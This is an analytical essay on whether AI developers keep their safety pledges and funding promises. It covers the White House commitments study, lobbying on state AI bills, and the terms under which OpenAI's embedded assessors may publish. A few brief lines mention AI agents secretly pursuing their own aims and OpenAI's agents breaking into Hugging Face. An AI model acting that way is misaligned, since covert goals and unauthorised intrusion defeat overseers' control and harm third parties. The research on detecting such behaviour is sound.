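AI companies have also made pledges as a group. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 of them, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and researching risks to society. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far all 16 could show they had kept their commitments.

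The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the White House's own words. For each company and indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if the documents showed it had met the indicator and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

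| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% each |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% each |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average score was 53.3%. Adobe's 36.7% is probably a misprint, since the published averages match only if Adobe scored 50%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

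A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done, and a company might sensibly keep quiet about how it guards its models. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off. High scores can also overstate what companies did. The best average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many companies passed only because they made no such products. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

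OpenAI ranked first without having delivered its most famous safety pledge, which is the clearest example of the scores' limits. It got the point for advancing AI safety research seven months after it had disbanded the Superalignment team. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures, not press reports, and they gave credit for a good step even when a company also did something that contradicted it. OpenAI probably deserved the point, since it did plenty of other safety research and the White House hadn't asked for a particular amount.

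The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies partly promised to do what they were already doing.

### What makes a pledge checkable?

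These cases went wrong, or became impossible to judge, for different reasons. OpenAI gave a percentage without saying clearly what it was a percentage of. The foundation set no deadline for its $25 billion and didn't say how it would split the money between its two causes. Anthropic named no recipients for its fund. The White House asked companies to protect children and advance privacy without saying what would count as doing so.

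An outsider can check a pledge if it has an amount, a baseline, a deadline, a recipient and public accounts. The baseline is the figure the amount is measured against. A sum in dollars doesn't need one, but a percentage does, and so does a promise of "additional" money, because nobody can tell whether money is additional without knowing the previous level of funding. The recipient can be a type of organisation at first, as long as the funder publishes names when it makes the awards. The accounts must record payments as well as approvals.

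| Pledge | Amount | Baseline | Deadline | Recipient | Public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023 | 20% | Unclear | Four years, pace unclear | A team, perhaps others too | None promised |
| First community fund, 2025 | $50 million | Not needed | Awards complete within a year | Named on award | Grant lists, tax return |
| Diseases and AI resilience, 2025 | $25 billion, no split | Not needed | None | Two broad causes | Tax returns |
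| Foundation's programmes, 2026 | At least $1 billion | Not needed | March 2027 | Four broad areas | Tax returns |
| Anthropic's fund, 2026 | 5% of shares, perhaps more | Undisclosed for the extra shares | None | None named | Details promised |

Wang and colleagues reach similar conclusions from the White House commitments. They recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that it suit the company making it. For example, a promise to guard model weights is of little use from a firm that trains no models. They also suggest that companies publish a report after about six months, explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. That last question is close to the test of a sincere funder, though a company's answer would need checking too.

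OpenAI could have made its 2023 promise checkable in a sentence or two. For example, it could have promised the Superalignment team at least 5% of the chips that OpenAI had under contract on 5 July 2023, in each of the next four years, with the same mix of old and new chips as the rest of the company. An auditor could have confirmed the percentage every July without revealing the number of chips, which is a commercial secret. Leike could then have pointed to a number when managers refused the team's requests, and reporters would not have needed anonymous sources to learn that something was wrong.

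Precise promises have drawbacks, even for a sincere funder. A charity that must spend $100 million by December may approve weak projects in November. A company that promises a fixed share of its chips can't easily adjust if a cheaper research method becomes available. These problems justify some flexibility, such as letting unspent money roll over for a year, but they don't explain why a funder would leave out the baseline or refuse to publish payments.

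Precise wording is also a signal of sincerity. If Larkfield and its insincere rival Dunmore each pledge $100 million "for AI resilience in the years ahead", the wording doesn't bind either of them to spend anything by a particular date. If they each promise $25 million a year to independent laboratories, with the payments published every January, Larkfield pays for work it wanted, but Dunmore must either pay or publicly break its promise, so it would prefer the vague version. A funder that chooses vague wording when it could easily have been exact therefore loses a little credibility, though not much, because nervous lawyers prefer vague wording too.

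Critics can make this worse by attacking only the promises they can check. They then criticise a funder that falls $10 million short of a clear $100 million target, but not one that pledged billions without a date. Sincere companies may learn to be vague as a result, much as firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model "clam up" when activists punish partial disclosure. It would be fairer to give an uncheckable pledge no credit until the funder starts paying.

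### Late results and small promises

Even when a pledge is well written, it can take months or years for outsiders to learn whether it was kept. They first heard about the Superalignment shortfall ten months after the announcement, and only because people leaked it. The 1–2% figure appeared almost three years after the announcement. A donor, job applicant or legislator trying to judge in August 2023 whether OpenAI meant what it said would have learned nothing useful from its record on this pledge.

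A rough interim check is to compare the share of the money paid with the share of the time elapsed. The foundation was eight months, or two-thirds of the way, into its one-year pledge of $1 billion. If "several hundred million" means $300 million, the foundation had paid 30% of the pledge, and if it means $700 million, it had paid 70%. The 30% figure would be alarming only if payments were still near that level a year after the approvals. The check doesn't work for the $25 billion pledge or Anthropic's fund because neither has an end date.

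The delivery rate also favours modest promises. A funder that pledges $50 million and pays all of it scores 100%. One that pledges $25 billion and pays a tenth scores 10%, but has given $2.5 billion, fifty times as much. If companies were judged by the rate alone, their safest strategy would be to promise only what they had already decided to spend.

Even the Superalignment team may have received a substantial research budget for its few dozen people. The New Yorker valued the promised 20% of compute at potentially more than $1 billion. At that price, 1–2% would be worth about $50 million to $100 million over four years, or roughly $10 million to $20 million for the ten months the team existed, and less if most of the chips were old. If OpenAI had promised 1%, it would have kept its word with the same chips, and the team would have known how much compute to plan for.

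A broken pledge is therefore usually stronger evidence about a funder's sincerity than a kept one. Suppose that 90% of sincere funders and 70% of insincere ones keep a modest pledge that journalists are watching (both numbers are invented). If an observer starts out 50% confident that a funder is sincere, a kept pledge should raise that to 56% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.3), and a broken one should lower it to 25% (a ratio of one-third). On these numbers, the community funds should slightly raise the observer's opinion of the OpenAI Foundation. The Superalignment episode should lower their opinion of OpenAI by more, and they should apply that lower opinion to the company's promises of further help that only its own staff can measure, such as the $1 billion of tools and training for cyberdefence.

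## Does the funding appear when regulation threatens?

When a company announces funding, outsiders can often see immediately whether it faces a regulatory threat, though they may wait years to learn whether it kept its pledge. Timing alone is weak evidence, since it looked suspicious for all three of the older research bodies, including the Health Effects Institute, which turned out well. To draw a stronger conclusion from timing, outsiders need a reason why a company would give under threat and an estimate of how often gifts and threats would coincide by chance.

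### Doing just enough to stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain this with a model of pre-emptive self-regulation, in which firms voluntarily do just enough to make a law not worth fighting for. The model is about pollution and has three stages. Firms first choose how far to cut their emissions, and can't reverse the choice. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes money and effort, because people have to learn about the problem, find allies and agree on a demand before they can lobby, and the firms will lobby against them. Finally, the firms make and sell their products under whatever rules result.

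Suppose a law would give the public protection worth $100 million, and a campaign for it would cost $40 million. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and comes out $60 million ahead. If the firms voluntarily provide protection worth $60 million, the law would add only another $40 million, which is what the campaign would cost, so nobody bothers. The firms have avoided the strictest part of the law and their own lobbying bill. (In the full model, the strictness of the law also depends on how much each side spends on lobbying.)

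The firms' effort depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If a campaign cost more than $100 million, the firms would face no threat and do nothing. If it cost $10 million, they would have to provide protection worth $90 million, and might prefer to fight the law. Between these extremes, the firms make more voluntary effort when campaigning is cheaper. Each firm would also like its rivals to pay, so pre-emption works better when firms act together, for example through a trade association.

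Pre-emption can be good for the public. In the example, people end up with $60 million either way, but in the full model they do better than if they had campaigned against firms that had done nothing, provided that one side's lobbying doesn't much change how effective the other's is. Voluntary cuts raise the total protection that a campaign could win, so firms have to offer more to prevent a campaign.

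In the model, though, the public can see exactly what the firms have done, and the firms can't undo it. A pledge of AI defence funding without a deadline doesn't bind the firm, and people may overestimate how much protection the funding provides. If they mistake a small grant programme for protection worth $60 million, they will drop the campaign and get very little in return. That would be safety-washing, whereas a firm that really cuts its emissions to avoid a law has misled no one. A grant is also a poor substitute for cutting emissions because it leaves the funder's own product unchanged.

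### Toxic chemicals and conservation groups

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American manufacturers released into the environment. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. A new law required companies to report their releases from 1987 on, and the government first published the figures in June 1989, so campaigners could find out much more easily who was polluting.

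For each state and year, the researchers divided releases of the 17 chemicals by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of them. They measured the threat of regulation by membership per head in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Pollution might affect membership, since people who care about the environment may move to cleaner states, so the researchers predicted membership from facts such as education and voting and used the predicted figure instead.

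States with more predicted members had significantly lower releases per dollar of goods, and reduced them more over the period. The rates converged in every state except Montana. In 1991 the federal environment agency started a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals, with no penalty for failure. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, against 22% for the other reported chemicals, perhaps because companies saw the programme as a warning of future rules.

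This is decent evidence that firms respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they were trying to prevent a law. A state with many conservationists also has customers, workers and managers who dislike pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives for voluntary cuts, including avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. The researchers also had no figures from before 1987, so they couldn't measure the effect of publication. Still, comparing places with more and less threat of regulation is a better method than observing that one firm did something good shortly before a hearing.

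### AI announcements and regulatory events

There are far fewer observations for AI developers than for 50 states over six years. The table pairs each of 11 announcements with a regulatory event close to it in time. Several of the announcements aren't for AI defence, but a company could use any popular gift to make regulators more lenient.

| Date | Announcement | Regulatory event | Gap | Other possible reason |
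|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment pledge | White House commitments, 21 July | 16 days before | Recruiting researchers |
| 25 October 2023 | AI Safety Fund, over $10 million | Bletchley summit, 1 November | 7 days before | Keeping a July promise |
| 18 July 2025 | OpenAI's first community fund, $50 million | Attorneys general's review of its restructuring | During | Advisers' report the day before |
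| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge | Restructuring completed | Same day | New wealth |
| 1 December 2025 | OpenAI's $2 million for mental health research | Lawsuits over suicides and delusions | During | Evidence of harm |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion for the coming year | None of those listed | – | New wealth |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence | Eight states sue OpenAI, 14 October | 41 days before | July break-in, product launch |
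| 1 October 2026 | OpenAI Foundation's second community fund, $50 million | Same lawsuits | 13 days before | Yearly grant round |
| 18 October 2026 | Anthropic's 5% share fund | Same lawsuits, against a rival | 4 days after | Share sale |
| 2 November 2026 | OpenAI's Grid Protectors Program | Same lawsuits | 19 days after | Elections the next day |
| 12 November 2026 | OpenAI's $2 million for child-safety research | Same lawsuits | 29 days after | Paris Peace Forum |

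The AI Safety Fund looks like a clear example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it together a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Sumability's news summary *Frontier AI Model Forum Appoints Director, Launches $10M Safety Fund* mentions the summit alongside many countries' plans to regulate AI. But the companies themselves, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), called the fund an important part of fulfilling their White House commitment to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in AI systems. They connected the fund with politics openly, so no statistics are needed to show the link. Keeping a promise to a government isn't a sign of insincerity, though the companies may have made the promise to avoid a law.

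The four companies shared the cost with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded work on AI risk. The announcement gave only a combined total of more than $10 million, so the companies' share could have been much smaller. The Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its part.

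The first grants followed in April 2024. They went to researchers the fund had approached itself, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund asked for second-round proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building tools to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. By then the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was running the fund directly because the fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, was closing.

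The fund's later size is more informative than the one-week gap. In 2023 the companies said they expected more contributions from other partners. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still described the fund as "over $10 million" and was planning how to use what remained. OpenAI's research and development spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. Companies that created a fund to reassure politicians before a summit would have little reason to add to it afterwards. But they may have moved their money into their own programmes, which would be consistent with sincerity, so the fund's apparent lack of growth should count against them only slightly.

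OpenAI's gifts in 2025 are harder to interpret because the regulatory threat lasted for months, so almost anything it did for nonprofits that summer would have coincided with it. The company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. It announced the first community fund during their review, on 18 July, according to DigiBangla Tech's *OpenAI Opens Opportunities* (2025), which cites Reuters. OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* presents the fund as a response to the report of its Nonprofit Commission, published the day before. But OpenAI had set up the commission in April, when the review was already under way.

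The $25 billion pledge came on the day Taylor announced the completed restructuring. By then a public promise could no longer influence the regulators' decision, though OpenAI might have told them about the pledge privately beforehand. The foundation repeated the community fund in 2026, when it no longer needed approval from the attorneys general. That is mild evidence that the first fund was more than a way to win them over.

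### Testing for more than coincidence

A list of near-misses and matches looks persuasive mainly because people notice the matches. A fair test starts with two complete lists, one of announcements and one of regulatory events, compiled by rules that the observer fixes before looking at the dates. The observer then chooses a window, such as 30 days either side of an event, and counts how many announcements fall inside one. If the announcements had nothing to do with regulation, the number to expect is:

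expected matches = number of announcements × share of all days inside a window

A window of 30 days either side of an event covers 61 days, so four events spread evenly over a year cover 67% of it, and five cover 84%. If windows cover 70% of the year and a company makes ten announcements, an average of seven would fall inside a window by chance, and nine or more would do so about 15% of the time. If the windows covered only 20% of the year, seven or more would fall inside one by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

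The same figures limit how much an observer can learn from a single match. Suppose sincere funders ignore the regulatory calendar and insincere ones always announce near an event. If the windows cover 70% of days, sincere funders match by chance 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7, and an observer who started at even odds drops only to a 41% probability of sincerity. If the windows cover 20% of days, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability drops to 17%. Real insincere funders don't match every time, so a match would lower the probability less in both cases.

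Autumn 2026 shows how easily funding announcements can fall near a regulatory threat by chance. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm to minors. Counting only that event, the window of 30 days either side runs from 14 September to 13 November and covers 61 of the 91 days from 1 September to 30 November, or 67%. Four of the table's five autumn announcements fall inside it. If the five dates were random, at least four would do so 47% of the time. Adding the elections of 3 November raises the coverage to 86% but adds no matches, and chance alone would then produce an average of 4.3 matches, slightly more than the four observed.

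A narrower window of seven days either side of the lawsuits covers 16% of the period, and only one of the five announcements, Anthropic's share fund, falls inside it. At least one of the five would fall inside by chance 59% of the time, and the states weren't suing Anthropic. The table isn't a complete list and five announcements are very few, so this calculation can't rule out that the companies chose their dates for political reasons, but the dates aren't proof that they did.

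An observer can improve the test by using the date a programme began instead of the date of its press release. For instance, OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* carried a notice about the second community fund on 15 June 2026, four months before the lawsuits, so the October match in the table no longer holds. Product announcements are a good comparison. If they fall near regulatory events as often as funding announcements do, the company probably just makes a lot of announcements. The order of events also matters, because a gift before a decision can influence it, while one afterwards may be damage control or required by a settlement.

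Even a well-designed test will overstate the evidence if it treats announcements as independent. Companies release news in clusters, so a single decision can lead to four announcements in a fortnight near a hearing, which would be counted as four matches. The best design would copy the pollution study and test whether developers under heavier threat of regulation give more than similar developers under lighter threat. There are only a handful of large developers, so collecting enough cases might take many years.

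### Other reasons to announce then

Even if announcements cluster around threats of regulation, those threats may not have caused them, because accidents and harms create practical problems as well as political ones. OpenAI's cyberdefence promise, for example, followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which made new rules more likely but also showed that defenders needed help. A sincere funder might have acted at the same time. The date also suited OpenAI commercially, because *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers subsidised access to the company's own security products, which it could hardly have done before they existed.

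A company can likewise learn about real risks from lawsuits. When OpenAI invited proposals for its $2 million of mental health research, it faced several suits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or created delusions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The suits may have frightened the company or convinced it that the problem deserved study. Internal records could help distinguish these explanations. If they showed that staff had reported the problem a year earlier and managers had refused to pay for research until the suits arrived, fear of litigation would be the better explanation.

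Anthropic announced its share fund a month before selling its shares, and the sale is a strong alternative explanation for the timing. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, as saying that an early announcement helps investors "know what they're buying". Anthropic couldn't easily have given away 5% of the company after selling shares to people who hadn't been told. Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) connects the pledge with both the listing and growing public hostility to AI. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accused the company of trying to "curry public favor" while keeping control. But Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, which it gave as an example of what the new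 fund might support, so its interest in the cause predates the listing.

New wealth may be enough to explain the OpenAI Foundation's largest promises. The foundation couldn't have pledged $25 billion before it received its stake in OpenAI through the restructuring. The same agreement with regulators provided that wealth and ended the regulatory threat, so the dates can't show which of the two led to the pledge. The foundation's next large announcement, of at least $1 billion in funding, came five months later (Fortune, 2026). That delay is about what one would expect from a new grant-maker that still had to recruit an executive director.

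The timing of the Grid Protectors Program is ambiguous. OpenAI's public policy news page, *Global Affairs*, lists it for 2 November, the day before the elections. OpenAI may have wanted voters and politicians to see it, or the policy staff may have just finished their work that week.

### Do the companies support rules that require what they fund?

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motive than the timing of its funding. A company that pays for safety testing to head off a testing law is likely to oppose that law. A sincere funder is likely to accept one, since it wants the work done anyway and the law would make its competitors do it too. Three state bills allow a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying.

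| Bill | Main requirements | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety plans and testing for the most expensive models | Opposed it | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave the amended bill cautious support |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Did not endorse it, asked for an alternative route to compliance | Endorsed it |
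| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | Safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Supported the final version | Criticised an early version, supported the final one |

OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. On SB 53, it wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. These are respectable reasons, and a developer facing 50 different state laws could spend a lot on paperwork that makes nobody safer. But a preference for federal rules is convenient when Congress isn't close to passing any, so the argument is more credible from a company that backs a specific federal bill with similar duties.

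Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before a disaster, and said the bill was too prescriptive while companies were still learning how to test their models. After legislators amended it, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic preferred federal rules to SB 53, but said AI was advancing too fast to wait for them. Its co-founder Jack Clark called an early version of the RAISE Act too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller firms. Anthropic's critics replied that the bill covered only very large developers. They see the company's lobbying as an effort to weaken rules it praises in public.

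Election spending shows a wider gap, though some of the money belongs to executives rather than their companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped to found it. Hashim describes its aim as discouraging AI regulation. The group backed a ban on state AI laws that would not have put an equivalent federal standard in their place, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that federal rules should replace state ones.

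By mid-October 2026 Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost a congressional primary to Micah Lasher, who also favours strong federal regulation. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and some staff gave money to groups on the other side. Reporting in Hashim and Irwin's newsletter reportedly helped provoke the protest, so they aren't detached observers.

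Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In October the group gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills. Money from OpenAI's president, by contrast, went into a campaign against the sponsor of another safety law. Anthropic's spending is hard to explain as an attempt to pre-empt regulation.

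It still isn't proof of sincerity. Innes and Sam list encouraging stricter standards that "raise rivals' costs" among the motives. Anthropic already published safety plans before SB 53 required them, so the law added little to its costs and might add more to those of a less prepared competitor. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, also reads Anthropic's share papers as showing a company worried about its regulatory future. Friends in Congress would be useful to such a company whatever its views on safety.

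This lobbying evidence should raise an observer's estimate of Anthropic's sincerity a little and lower that of OpenAI's leaders somewhat more. It should have less effect on the estimate for OpenAI as a company, because its staff and president took opposite sides. A developer would provide much stronger evidence by supporting a rule that hurts it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". For example, a developer that supported compulsory outside testing just before its most profitable release, knowing the tests could delay it, would be giving up something an insincere rival would want to keep.

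## Can recipients criticise the company that pays them?

A company also takes a risk when it pays people who are free to criticise it. This freedom has two parts, and recipients can have one without the other. Their agreement must let them publish what they find and say what they like, and the company must be as willing to renew its critics' funding as anyone else's. At least some recipients must also know enough about the company to make criticisms that matter.

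Dunmore, the invented insincere developer, could fund 50 food banks with no conditions and renew every grant, but no food bank would have seen Dunmore's safety tests. Dunmore could instead fund a laboratory that had seen the tests, let it publish freely, and stop funding it after the first bad report.

### Grants to OpenAI's critics

PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that formed when OpenAI was considering ending its nonprofit's control of the company. The first community fund still gave PICO $450,000. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for American charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. Several early grantees belonged to the coalition, according to Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built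 one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026).

This is good evidence that recipients' contracts leave them free to criticise the funder. A funder that wanted to punish the coalition could have left its members out, since it had thousands of other applicants. A cynic would answer that the money might soften the members' criticism. PICO's plan for the coalition included urging the foundation to give away more, which is easier for a funder to tolerate than a claim that its models are dangerous.

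There is hardly any evidence yet on whether grants are renewed fairly. The OpenAI Foundation says that only a small number of recipients in the 2026 round were returning grantees. If PICO didn't get a 2026 grant, neither did most earlier grantees that had never criticised OpenAI. The 2026 grants do at least let recipients use a competitor's AI or none, so accepting one needn't make a charity dependent on OpenAI's products.

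Few of these recipients are well placed to scrutinise OpenAI. Vox found that most of the first grantees had little or no connection to AI or technology. The 2026 recipients include a jazz workshop in Nashville and a legal aid office in Bakersfield. They can object to OpenAI's politics or its effect on their town, but they can't know what its unreleased models do in testing. The local newsrooms in the 2026 round are a partial exception, because investigating powerful organisations is part of their job.

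### The small print in Coca-Cola's contracts

A contract announced as "unrestricted" may still contain restrictions. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) compared Coca-Cola's public promises about research with its agreements. The company said that the scientists it funded had full control of their studies, and that it encouraged them to publish and had no right to stop them. Between 2015 and 2018 a campaign group, U.S. Right to Know, sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries. The replies came to 87,013 pages but included only five research agreements, with four universities in the United States and Canada.

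The agreements' publication terms were fairly ordinary. Coca-Cola could comment on drafts, but researchers were mostly free to ignore its comments. It could also delay a paper to protect a patent or its commercial interests. Its agreement with the University of South Carolina's research foundation allowed delays of up to 120 days.

The clauses on ending a study gave the company more power. Under the South Carolina agreement, Coca-Cola could stop the work on 15 days' notice without giving a reason. A Louisiana State University research centre studying what people drink when they exercise in the heat would also have had to hand over all its unfinished work. A funder with that power hardly needs a right to block papers, because it can end a study before the researchers have written one.

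Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these clauses to suppress an unfavourable result. The company dropped one health programme in South Carolina without telling the researchers why, but nothing in the emails linked this to their findings. The sample is small, all five agreements predate the principles that Coca-Cola published in 2016, and one member of Steele's team helps to run the group that sent the requests. Coca-Cola repeated to The BMJ (2019) that it has no right to prevent publication and doesn't make funding conditional on results. This fairly describes most of the publication clauses but leaves out the termination clauses.

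The emails show that a grant described as "unrestricted" can come with restrictions. A published paper from South Carolina acknowledged an "unrestricted research grant" from Coca-Cola, but the university official responsible for such contracts had written that the studies were not unrestricted. At the University of Toronto, a draft agreement gave Coca-Cola the right to approve or reject anything the university wrote about the grant. The researcher, John Sievenpiper, complained that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'", and Coca-Cola agreed instead that both sides would consult each other in good faith. Recipients can therefore bargain over terms, at least when the funder wants to keep them as recipients.

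Steele and colleagues recommend that journals publish the funding agreement with each paper and that companies list the studies they end early. An AI developer could do both for its own grants at almost no cost.

### Self-censorship

Contracts can't show what researchers decide not to write. *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* reports that Coca-Cola, which paid for the project, required a global study but otherwise had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The researchers also set up an external board to assess the science and the sponsor's role. Yet Steele and colleagues cite an earlier study of emails between Coca-Cola and the project's lead investigators as evidence that researchers try to stay on good terms with the company and produce results it will like. Both accounts could be accurate, because grateful researchers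 may soften their criticism without being told to.

Some scientists have admitted to holding back results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* cites an older survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, a fifth of whom had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28% (about 5.6% of everyone surveyed) had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The figure combines delays that sponsors demanded with delays that scientists chose, so we can't tell how much was self-censorship. Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that allow only short delays, for patents and confidential information.

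*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) brought the argument to computer science. It compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and argued that both industries used it to look responsible, steer the questions scientists study and find sympathetic experts. It also surveyed how common technology company funding was among AI academics. A survey like this measures how many people could come under pressure, but not how they behaved, and a professor with a Google grant may be one of Google's harshest critics. Some groups that test AI models have since begun to publish the terms they work under, which provides more direct evidence.

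### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Some of their staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". They can observe far more than a community group can, but they accept much more restrictive contracts.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish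 any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo's team of six has four months and works under somewhat different terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

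| Recipient | What OpenAI or its foundation provides | Limits on what it can publish | What it is placed to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICO California | $450,000 | Only the standard rules for charities | OpenAI's public conduct and governance |
| Transluce | Computing costs, devices, workspace | Possible redactions, nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation |
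| Apollo Research | Access to models and records, tools, computing power | Possible redactions, employees' remarks need confirmation | Whether models work against their developers' intentions |

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because no developer will show outsiders its training methods and then let them publish everything. PICO's contract can be generous partly because PICO has no secrets to reveal. But the ban on results about internal-only models is broader than it needs to be to protect trade secrets. Developers usually keep their newest models internal at first, so the ban covers the findings most likely to delay a release.

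Both groups can tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions have weakened a report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the deal. They are valuable because they discourage censorship. OpenAI can still remove the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion, but readers will learn that it removed something important.

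OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers often accept similar delays so that criminals can't use a flaw before it is fixed. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, serves that purpose. Without one, a company could keep postponing publication by leaving the repair unfinished.

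Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has a different conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing such an offer makes an assessor look independent, but it might still be careful about what it publishes if it hopes for another. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

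### What happened to people who criticised AI companies

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released most former staff from their promises and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The threat could have deterred criticism without OpenAI ever carrying it out, so any measure that counts only actual punishments could miss its effect.

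In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. It was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor who sought $134 billion, and its lawyers were looking for links between Musk and the critics. That is a legitimate purpose, but the lawyers also asked for internal messages about how the groups organised and raised money. One subpoena went to the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the same coalition as PICO. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission, called the subpoenas "distressing" and that some advocates saw them as intimidation. OpenAI did not respond to the Chronicle's questions.

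A coalition member could therefore get a grant or a subpoena from the same organisation within months. The simplest explanation is that different people at OpenAI made the two decisions. But a small charity deciding whether to speak out will probably remember the subpoena more than the grant, because answering a subpoena costs money and exposes private messages.

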